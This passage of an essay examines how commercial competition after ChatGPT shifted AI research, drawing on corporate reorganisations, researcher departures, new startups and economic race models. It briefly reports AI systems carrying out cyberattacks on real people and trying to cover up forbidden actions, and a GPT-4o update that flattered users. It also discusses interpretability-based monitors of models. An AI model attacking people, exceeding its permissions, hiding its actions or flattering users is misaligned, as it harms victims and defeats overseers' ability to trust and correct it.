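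The study also doesn't isolate the effect of ChatGPT, since its main figures combine nearly three years before the launch with a little over two years after it. The researchers argue that OpenAI used to study how people misused its released models and later turned to extreme risks and profitable uses. They blame both commercial incentives and the belief that the greatest danger will come from a model acting on its own. Many people in AI safety held that belief long before ChatGPT, and it would have drawn research towards alignment and away from problems such as medical errors even if no company had been in a hurry.

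Strauss and colleagues also saw signs that organisations published less generative-AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. This fits Jeff Dean's 2023 rule that Google should turn work into products before publishing it. But research on language models was growing quickly worldwide in 2024, so a broad decline may partly reflect papers that had not yet reached the database. The database also appears to be missing OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations.

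In the month the study came out, OpenAI ran into one of the problems the study describes as neglected. It released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, then withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour "'felt' slightly off", CNBC reports, but OpenAI went ahead because users who tried it had liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call". Its tests included a very good measure of popularity but no good measure of flattery, which more research on how chatbots affect their users might have supplied.

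### Anthropic's interpretability team

A company can also do more safety research while planning less far ahead. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand the whole mechanism inside a language model by breaking the model down into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. In December 2026, team member Jack Lindsey announced that over the previous year the team had moved substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

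Lindsey's reasons for the move to shorter-term work were technical, not competitive. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to get, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them. The company already runs some of these monitors on models in use, though the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

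Anthropic also had more urgent uses for its interpretability researchers than before. Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey argues that interpretability is well suited to answering this. The team has put a good deal of effort into these investigations.

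Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues described moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems they could solve directly, using experiments to measure their progress. The team had already published disappointing results from applying sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a model's activity into meaningful parts, to practical tasks. Two teams at rival companies reached much the same conclusion about their field, which makes the scientific explanation more convincing, although the second team could have been influenced by the first team's published reasons.

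Competition probably influenced this change indirectly. Lindsey's team needs monitors soon because models are becoming more capable and harder to read, and companies are improving them quickly, partly to stay ahead of one another. If progress had been slower, the team might have had another five years to pursue a full explanation. Lindsey does not say this himself, and he presents the change as a choice about where the team can do the most good.

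Anthropic's team still plans to do some slower, basic research on how models think and on how training in one situation affects their behaviour in others. But it is betting that partial tools will be enough for the next few years. If they are not, fewer people will have been working on the complete explanation that could replace them.

### A delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay.

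Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its most powerful models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). At Google and Meta, staff had mostly moved the other way, from research and review to products. Such moves are good evidence of a company's priorities if they last, and it is too early to know whether this one will.

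*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a long time when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. One reader, Roger Dearnaley, replied that the delay was only one of several sacrifices in the essay. But Anthropic's researchers could presumably make up some of the lost time in the other stages of building a model.

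A six-week delay could hurt Anthropic's sales considerably and still make little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous model, since other companies were free to carry on. The effect on sales matters more to the question of whether competition forces companies to neglect safety, and Anthropic was evidently prepared to accept it. But six weeks is less than the usual gap between the leading American developers, so Anthropic could expect to stay near the front. If a company accepted a six-month delay, that would be much stronger evidence that companies can put safety ahead of competition.

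In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies had to slow down how quickly they improved AI models so that work on the risks could keep up. He also conceded that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", could make those risks worse.

### The race to the top

Amodei nevertheless thinks that competition can improve safety, and he founded Anthropic partly on that theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top". If one company becomes known for a responsible practice, it attracts researchers who care about it, and competitors have to copy the practice or lose those researchers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

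He does not name the companies or the practices in this account, and he has an obvious interest in believing it. But *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous post criticizing his strategy, agrees in part, accepting that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The post argues that Anthropic is racing as fast as it can towards the most powerful AI it thinks it can control, and that this is deeply flawed.

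Competition has also brought money to safety research that makes products better. OpenAI and others developed methods for training language models on people's judgements partly as alignment research, and the same methods made ChatGPT pleasant to use. A company trying to build the best chatbot has a strong reason to fund more of this work, but much less reason to study whether people become too attached to the chatbot. Strauss and colleagues' figures roughly fit this pattern.

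Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic builds the most capable models to gain influence, it encourages other companies to build more capable models as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even the best current practices are far from adequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says that the Race to the Top on safety works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to accept second place.

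Anthropic loosened its responsible scaling policy earlier in 2026. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West describes the old policy as effectively a promise to stop building models if their capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. That policy had committed Anthropic in advance, whereas the November delay was voluntary and concerned one training run. An advance commitment is most useful when competition gives executives a reason to change their minds, though a reader who trusts Amodei's judgement may not mind relying on voluntary delays.

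Many people who build these models think competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to make slowing down possible. It describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Its supporters included people with the authority to propose a delay at their own companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, as did John Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment work after Leike left and was by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company. Shengjia Zhao, whom Zuckerberg had named chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs, also supported it.

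Competition could have raised safety spending, as OpenAI's spokesperson suggested, and still have left the tests of each new model more rushed. If a company doubles its safety staff while building four times as many models, it has half as many safety staff per model. Total spending may matter more for research on general problems, such as how to tell whether a model is lying, because one good answer could help with every model.

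Outsiders can't yet calculate either figure for most companies. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish a snapshot of how it allocates compute and wants independent evaluators to monitor such numbers. If OpenAI had done the same in 2023, outsiders could easily have told whether the Superalignment team was getting its promised 20% of compute.

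In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also proposed laws to supplement the Race to the Top. They would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. They would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI. Companies that compete on safety can set an example, but competitors can ignore it if they see an advantage in doing so. A law would remove that advantage, at least in the country that passed it.

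## Researchers who left, and the companies they founded

When a long-horizon project loses its place at Google or Meta, its researchers may continue it elsewhere. According to Fortune (2026), DeepMind once bragged that no one ever left. By 2026, several of its best-known scientists had left, as had the founder of Meta's laboratory and a co-founder of OpenAI, and investors had put more than a billion dollars into some of their new companies. But most people who left DeepMind joined its competitors.

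### Departures from Google DeepMind

The most detailed figures come from Zeki Data's August 2026 analysis, which used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, but not managers, executives, interns or people who deal with customers.

Nolan reports that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about 2 to 1. DeepMind was still growing, but its competitors had higher ratios in 2025, with 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. DeepMind's share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki recorded no sharper regional fall at any major AI laboratory.

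These figures may make DeepMind's position look worse than it was, because the ratio of hires to departures can fall when hiring slows, even if no more people leave. A laboratory that hires 120 people in a quarter and loses 10 has a ratio of 12 to 1. That ratio drops to 2 to 1 if departures rise to 60, but also if departures stay at 10 and the laboratory hires only 20. The starting point was also unusual, because Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023. Brain researchers who updated the employer on their public profiles could have looked like new hires, and Nolan does not say how Zeki counted them.

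DeepMind's share of hires in the region depends on how many people other companies hired. If total hires there rose about 2.6 times, its share could have fallen from 49% to 18.6% without it hiring fewer people. OpenAI's research and engineering staff had grown by about 97% a year since 2022 and Anthropic's by 152%, so DeepMind would probably have lost some of its share whatever it did.

Zeki also compared the specialities of people who left DeepMind over 12 months with those of people who joined. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. This is a loss of share, though Nolan calls it a net loss. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Computer vision specialists also made up a larger share of leavers than of joiners,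 while the reverse was true for robotics and machine learning for science. Robotics and machine learning for science are further from Gemini's main business than language models are, so the data doesn't suggest that long-horizon researchers were leaving fastest.

Of the people who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, all of which were competing to build the most capable models. The remaining 40% includes everyone who joined a startup, a university or another employer, so only a minority can have left to do slower research outside the large AI companies.

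Zeki relies on public information, so it may undercount staff. It also benefits from striking results because it sells its data, which Zeki Data (2025) advertises as the most accurate of its kind. But the venture-capital firm SignalFire had found a similar pattern a year earlier. Engineers were almost 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way, according to Fortune (2025). Google's difficulties with Gemini 3.5 Pro came later, so they can't have started the movement.

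### Why people left

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's more research-minded staff had begun to look elsewhere, and that an unusually large number had left to start companies and taken friends with them. DeepMind employees also attributed departures to burnout, frustration at being behind, and large cash offers from competitors. One employee described "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs", where shares could make staff rich once the companies went public. Google responded with large retention and equity bonuses for some people.

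Others objected to Google's defence work. In February 2025 Google dropped a public commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. After it signed its classified-use agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026, more than 580 employees signed a letter urging Sundar Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June and said the agreement prompted his decision, Nolan reports. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so researchers who shared Turner's objections had a reason to go there. Those objections would not explain a move to OpenAI, which signed a deal similar to Google's.

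Zeki's data can't distinguish these people from researchers who left because a manager cancelled a ten-year project. Founders are easier to judge because they have had to tell investors what they want to work on.

### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver, one of the main researchers behind AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026. In April the London company raised a $1.1 billion seed round at a valuation of $5 billion. A seed round is a startup's first substantial investment and is normally a few million dollars. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, calls Ineffable's the largest ever in Europe.

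Silver wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, without starting from human-written text. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the systems Silver has in mind "superlearners". The method worked very well in Go because the rules define a win, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Outside games, somebody has to decide what counts as success, and the program may have to gather experience slowly or in a simulation that leaves out something important. Nobody knows whether the approach can produce general intelligence.

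In September the company added six people with the title of "cofounder". Four had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, a program that could beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II.

Ineffable's programme is clearly long-horizon. Of the new companies, Ineffable is the most like DeepMind before ChatGPT, with the same goal, the same preferred method and some of the same people.

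### AMI Labs

Yann LeCun left Meta to pursue an alternative to LLMs. His company, AMI Labs, announced a $1.03 billion funding round on 10 March 2026 in *Official launch* (2026). Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors include Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture fund and Jeff Bezos's investment office. AMI is based in Paris and has teams in New York, Montreal and Singapore.

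AMI trains its world models mainly on visual data and wants them to plan several steps ahead, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. LeCun's design, called JEPA, leaves out unpredictable details. For example, a model trained on video of a street might learn where a car is likely to go without predicting how every leaf on a tree will move.

According to Dina, LeCun argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. This is a good reason to train models on video, but it doesn't show that JEPA can learn from video as a child does.

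AMI's long-term goal is a general-purpose world model that can automate tasks in many industries, though LeCun has said that the first models will come "quickly", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* reports that he has suggested Meta might be one of the first customers, and that AMI does not plan to compete with ChatGPT or Claude. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta did not invest but that the two companies planned a partnership. AMI's research is long-horizon in the same sense as Ineffable's, but AMI is trying to find paying users earlier. If those users want something narrower than a general world model, such as better control software for a factory robot, LeCun may face a milder version of the conflict he had at Meta.

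### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean and three colleagues left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop. On 2 December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, including LeCun, also invested. The company did not disclose its valuation, but Business Insider had reported in August that it was discussing one of around $10 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*.

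The company wants to automate research by having AI agents propose an experiment, run it, study the result and try again, with thousands of experiments running at once. It is starting with machine-learning research, so Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop* calls the company its own first customer. Later targets include better medicines and cheaper solar energy.

By December, Discovery Loop had 43 staff and had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on its own models and infrastructure, though many of the loops may have ended in changes that nobody kept. Dean also wrote that the team was at least ten times as productive per person as teams its members had seen elsewhere, but he did not identify those teams or the metrics.

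Dean told the New York Times that outside Google he and his colleagues "might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", Axios reports. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. This allows them to be patient but doesn't require it. Dean also said the idea came together only in the weeks before he left, according to GeekWire, so it was not an old project that Google had denied chips.

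Dean's final goal is long-horizon, but his first stage is close to what the large laboratories are already doing. OpenAI is also trying to automate AI research, and Sergey Brin wanted Google's Gemini staff to use AI to improve AI. Discovery Loop has begun sharing early results with a few companies but has not yet defined its commercial plans, according to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). If its machine learning tools sell well, the company will have a strong reason to keep improving them and postpone work on solar energy.

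### Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence and Oak Lab

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Antonoglou had worked directly with Silver on AlphaGo, but their companies otherwise have little in common. Reflection began with AI agents for programming, and in October 2025 it announced that it had raised $2 billion to build large models that anyone could download. Both are practical lines of work with strong competitors, so Reflection is better described as another competitor than as a place for long-horizon work. Its models could still help long-horizon research elsewhere, because university scientists could study and modify them.

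Ilya Sutskever took nearly the opposite course when he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after resigning from OpenAI, where he had helped lead the Superalignment team. The founders said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Investors had put in about $3 billion by April 2025. No large company has made its researchers such a promise, and the plan is the most long-horizon of all. It is also hard to check, because Safe Superintelligence published almost nothing about its research in its first year. The company still lost Gross to a competitor when Meta hired him in 2025.

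Kahn includes Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable among the "neolabs", new companies trying to build the most advanced AI. Veterans of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic founded many of them. Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, has cofounded another new lab, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. This is close to the continual learning that Jerry Tworek found hard to pursue at OpenAI. Sutton thinks "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns something new, is "totally curable".

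### Investors compared with corporate laboratories

A seed round gives founders protection that corporate researchers lack, because investors have already handed over the money and can't move the staff to another project. Google could put John Jumper on a coding team when it fell behind Anthropic, but Silver's investors can't reassign him that way.

But the protection lasts only as long as the money. Google kept covering DeepMind's losses because it earned so much from search. If Ineffable lost money as fast as DeepMind did in 2019, its $1.1 billion would last about 20 months. Ineffable can presumably spend more slowly than a lab of DeepMind's size, though large experiments have become more expensive. When the money runs low, Silver will have to persuade investors again, which will be easier with a promising result than with a ten-year plan.

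The startups have much less compute than the companies their founders left. In 2026, Google plans to spend more than Discovery Loop's entire seed round every three days. The founders could still be better off, because a startup can give all its chips to one idea, while a researcher at Google or OpenAI may get a tiny share of a huge supply. They may also need help from Google, which is supplying Discovery Loop with computing power for at least its first year, according to GeekWire. Ineffable chose Google Cloud to provide Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

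By investing in Discovery Loop, Alphabet can also profit if Dean's idea works, without paying the whole cost or finding room for it beside Gemini. Unless its agreement with Dean provides otherwise, Alphabet gives up control of the research and any right to keep the results from competitors in exchange.

The new companies do not generally give researchers more freedom to publish. SiliconANGLE, citing TechCrunch, reports that AMI will publish academic papers and release some of its technology as open source, which fits LeCun's long-held view that scientists need to discuss their work. But a startup without revenue has few assets besides its ideas and its people. Google could afford to give away AlphaFold because it had advertising revenue, while AMI may find it harder to keep sharing its work if a competitor starts using its methods. Dean has announced early results to a few companies without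 a similar promise to publish them.

Failure also has different consequences at a startup. When a project ended at DeepMind, its researchers could usually move to another one, as many of the AlphaFold team did. Ineffable has no equivalent of Gemini to fall back on if reinforcement learning turns out not to be enough. Its founders would easily find other work and its investors have other companies, so the risk is mainly to the research. If the company closes, it may leave behind unfinished experiments that nobody else can use. Still, the field may be safer with several companies backing different methods than with one laboratory whose managers can abandon them all at once.

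Investors have mostly backed people who were already famous. LeCun had won a Turing Award, Silver had led the AlphaGo project, and Dean had led Google's AI research. In 2019 a doctoral student with an odd idea could go to FAIR and try it on Facebook's chips. Such a student could now apply to AMI or Ineffable, but would probably be hired to work on LeCun's idea or Silver's.

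## What the cases share, and how far ChatGPT explains them

Google and Meta had spent about three years reorganising around language models by the time David Silver, Yann LeCun and Jeff Dean left to start companies. The table lists the main changes at those two companies and at OpenAI. Its last column rates the evidence that competition caused each change, since most of the changes themselves are undisputed.

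| Case | When | What moved | Reason given | Evidence that competition caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR joins Reality Labs | June 2022 | Meta's research lab, to the virtual-reality division | Getting AI into products | None for ChatGPT, which came later |
| Google's code red | December 2022 | Research and Trust and Safety staff, to new products | The threat from ChatGPT | Strong |
| Everyday Robots closes | January 2023 | Some staff, to Google Research | Budget cuts | Weak |
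| Meta's protein team closes | Spring 2023 | About a dozen scientists, out of the company | A turn to AI that makes money, as the press reported | Weak |
| Google Brain and DeepMind merge | April 2023 | Researchers and chips, to one large-model effort | Speed, focus and, in later accounts, shared chips | Strong for the date, moderate for the merger itself |
| Google limits publishing | 2023 and 2025 | Papers, into longer reviews and delays | Protecting its lead, according to staff | Strong |
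| FAIR joins GenAI | January 2024 | The lab, to a product executive | Coordination and faster decisions | Moderate |
| Meta cuts AI jobs | October 2025 | About 600 positions, many at FAIR | Faster decisions | Fairly strong |
| OpenAI's experimental research | 2025–26 | Chips, to language models, according to staff | OpenAI rejects this account | Moderate |
| AlphaFold team breaks up | 2025–26 | Most authors, to Gemini, other sciences or Isomorphic Labs | Changed scientific priorities | Moderate for the coding transfers, weak for the rest |

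### The order of events at each company

Within five months of ChatGPT's launch, Google raised the alarm, reassigned staff, limited publishing and merged its two research groups. The best-known scientists left much later. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper's move to Anthropic became public a day later, according to The Next Web.

At Meta, researchers started leaving before most of the other steps. Many left after FAIR moved to Reality Labs in 2022, and more left during the 2023 dispute over chips. Goldman reported in April 2025 that at least eight top researchers had left in the previous year. Meta put FAIR under its chief product officer in January 2024 but did not tighten its review of papers until the autumn of 2025. It told Goldman that close work between FAIR and GenAI allowed better coordination and faster decisions. Pichai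 had given much the same reason for Google's merger.

OpenAI had no second laboratory to merge and was already publishing little. A former FAIR researcher told Goldman that the turn to generative AI was "happening industrywide", at Microsoft and Google as well as Meta, but little public evidence supports his claim about Microsoft.

The companies also had different things to lose. ChatGPT threatened Google's search advertising, while OpenAI had ChatGPT itself to protect. Meta faced no threat as direct, and its biggest reorganisation followed the failure of its own Llama 4, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

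The competitor that caused the alarm kept changing too. DeepSeek surprised Meta in January 2025, Gemini 3 set off OpenAI's code red that December, and Google spent much of 2026 trying to catch Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. ChatGPT directly explains the first round of changes at Google. It explains the later rounds only indirectly, by starting a race in which each company reacted to the others.

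### How a competitor can shorten a company's plans

Suppose a company can start one of two projects. The quick one will be worth 10 after one year, and the slow one will be worth 40 after eight. The company discounts future income at a rate r of 5% a year, because it could invest the money elsewhere in the meantime. There is also a yearly risk, λ, that a competitor gets there first and makes the project worthless. A project that will be worth V after T years then has a present value of

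V·e^(−(r+λ)T)

With no competitor, λ is 0, and the quick project is worth 9.5 today and the slow one 26.8, so the company should choose the slow one. If λ is 0.25, the quick project is worth 7.4 and the slow one 3.6, because the chance of finishing before anyone overtakes it is 78% for the quick project but only 14% for the slow one. The two are worth the same when λ is near 0.15. The formula adds λ to r, so a patient manager who fears a competitor makes the same choice as an impatient manager without one. Outsiders who see a company drop its slow projects can't tell from this alone which kind of manager it has.

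These numbers are invented, and giving both projects the same λ is often wrong. Many companies are trying to improve language models, while few are trying, as Silver is, to reach superintelligence without human-written text. If λ is 0.5 for the quick project and 0.05 for the slow one, they are worth 5.8 and 18.0, and competition has made the slow project relatively more attractive. A company can avoid a race by working on something nobody else is attempting, provided it can wait for results.

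A competitor can also shorten a company's plans by threatening the company's existing revenue. Suppose the quick project is a chatbot that would also protect search revenue worth 20. It would then be worth 30 after a year, or 28.5 today, which is more than the slow project is worth even with λ at 0. This is closer to Google's position in December 2022, when its managers feared for the search business rather than fearing that somebody would overtake AlphaFold.

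The threat to Google's search business explains only part of the pressure, which continued after search was safe. Search revenue grew strongly in late 2025, but early in 2026 Google still moved Jumper from protein research to a coding team. By then the company was trying to win a new market as well as defend search.

### Economic research on racing

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, argue that when a field becomes more valuable, companies can do more research in it but choose worse projects. They illustrate this with a vaccine worth 10 and a drug worth 6. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because people need it less. Society gains 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the drug does, but the drug is easier to invent.

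Suppose one company has invented the drug and the others turn to the vaccine, which is now worth 5. If two companies compete for it, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 2.5 before discounting. If ten compete, each company's chance is worth only 0.5. The more competitors a company has, the less it can expect from the second invention, and the more it gains by being first with something easy.

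Bryan and colleagues studied drug companies' choices in the first half of 2020, before governments began to subsidise Covid-19 vaccines heavily. They estimated that 74% more companies would have worked on vaccines in the arrangement best for society. Most of that gap would have closed if companies had earned the full social value of their inventions. Racing widened the gap, but the main cause was that vaccines benefit many people who don't pay for them.

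This is probably the closest match in economics to what happened in AI after 2022. ChatGPT made language models look far more valuable, which drew in money and new companies. Total research spending could therefore rise while each company turned to work it could finish sooner. But the Covid-19 estimate also suggests that racing isn't the only cause, since basic research in AI has always benefited people who don't pay for it.

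Racing does not always favour easy work. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that companies also take on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger part of the value. AGI fits this description, at least for people like Sergey Brin, who expected a "final race" to it. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find that companies in competitive markets put too many resources into the most rewarding areas and tackle good problems too soon. Many companies improving the same kind of model could be an example, even though the goal is ambitious.

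There is better evidence that competition makes researchers rush individual projects. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who determine protein structures by experiment, the kind of work that supplied AlphaFold's training data. In their model, a scientist who keeps working on a structure improves it but risks losing the credit to somebody else. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. The study covered researchers competing for credit, not companies competing for customers, but it suggests that an employer can reduce the pressure on its staff to rush by rewarding something other than finishing first.

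### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI nine years before ChatGPT. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster. The enmity between teams, e, is 0 if they don't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

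A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the five teams dislike one another only half as much, it falls to 60%.

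This argument about safety also applies to long-horizon research if that research uses chips and people that would otherwise help a company finish its next model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes a similar assumption about safety, that responsible development adds less to a company's speed than other investments would, though it may still add something. Meta's protein research easily met this condition, but OpenAI's work on reasoning models did not, because it soon produced better models. OpenAI funded that work even when few people saw the need.

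The model also has a single winner, which hasn't been true of the AI business so far. Google was behind in 2022 and competitive by 2025, and Meta recovered from Llama 4 in about 18 months. Second place has been worth a great deal. A company that understood this could have been more patient, but an executive who believes only one company can win the race to AGI will still behave roughly as the model predicts.

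Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can't respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop, and each further step adds to the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop if the other did too. They can both stop if each quickly sees what the other is doing and trusts it to behave rationally. If they have little trust, both continue until the disaster happens.

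Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Their answers are evidence that both men felt constrained by competition, but don't show that either would have spent the extra time on exploratory research.

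### Competition as a reason to do more research

Competition can also make companies innovate more. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They measured innovation by the patents of 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were in each of 17 industries.

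Innovation could itself change profit margins, so Aghion and colleagues also used privatisations, the European single market and decisions by the British competition authority, which had increased competition for reasons unrelated to innovation. They found a curve of the same shape when they used these changes.

In Aghion and colleagues' explanation, a company's research effort depends on how much it gains by moving ahead. Suppose a technological leader earns 10, a follower earns nothing and two firms at the same level earn 4 each because they avoid fighting over prices. Either of the equal firms can gain 6 by taking the lead. If competition becomes so fierce that equal firms earn nothing, taking the lead is worth 10, so they try harder, which is called the escape-competition effect. But a follower that catches up now gains nothing at first, instead of 4, so followers try less hard. More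 competition encourages research overall when competition is weak, because more industries then have evenly matched firms, but reduces it when competition is already intense, because more industries then have a leader and a discouraged follower.

The leading AI developers have mostly been within months of one another, so this theory predicts that competition made them innovate more. Their spending and release speed fit the prediction. But patents don't show how long the work behind them took, and a company could produce more of them by giving up its slowest projects. Later studies also conflict on how competition from Chinese imports affected patenting, with one finding an increase in Europe and another a decrease in the United States.

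### The decline of corporate science before AI

Large American companies were already withdrawing from research when deep learning was still an academic speciality. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied more than 4,000 listed companies between 1980 and 2006. Among those that had published research in the early 1980s, the number of scientific articles per company fell by about a quarter each decade, from roughly 19 a year to 14. The fall was steepest in leading journals. IBM published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its annual patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

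Arora and colleagues considered three explanations that also apply to AI laboratories. Research might have become less valuable to companies, it might have become more expensive, or companies might have stopped publishing it. They used stock-market prices to help distinguish these explanations. If research had become more expensive, a company's existing knowledge should have gained value because it would cost more to replace. Instead, investors came to value companies' past publications less, while the value of their patents held steady. They concluded that research had probably become less profitable for the company doing it, although inventors still relied on science as much as before. In an earlier version of the work, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), they associated the change with globalisation and with companies focusing on fewer lines of business.

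A further cause is that competitors use what a company publishes. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, examined 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and found that companies do more research when their own inventions draw on it and less when their rivals' inventions do. OpenAI's use of the transformer, which Google had published, is an example that was very costly for Google. This evidence suggests that Google would have reduced its research as well as its publishing, unless limiting publication kept enough of the benefit inside the company.

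Google Brain and FAIR were exceptions to the older decline. That makes the return to products after 2022 seem less surprising, and it might well have happened without ChatGPT. But the older decline took decades, while Google reorganised its AI research in five months.

### The cost cuts of 2022 and 2023

Google and Meta were laying off thousands of people when they began to reorganise their research. The layoffs are a good explanation for the end of Everyday Robots and Meta's Probability team, and perhaps for the end of the protein team.

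Financial pressures don't explain what happened later. If Meta had dropped exploratory work only because it was short of money, it could have revived some of that work when spending recovered. Goldman reported in April 2025 that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure that year, yet Meta cut jobs at FAIR six months later.

### Changes that began before ChatGPT

Meta was already trying to get more AI into products when it reorganised in June 2022, before ChatGPT's launch. It gave product groups ownership of the company's AI systems on condition that they invest in "a balanced portfolio", supporting existing systems while advancing the technology. It also moved its Responsible AI organisation to another team. Microsoft made its largest cut to the ethics and society team that October, and companies' share of papers at leading AI conferences had peaked by 2021.

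Meta might therefore have brought FAIR closer to its products even if ChatGPT had not launched. The same argument is much weaker for Google, which went from defending its caution about chatbots to reassigning staff to build one within two months. If a gradual change was already under way there, it sped up greatly in a few weeks.

### Finished projects

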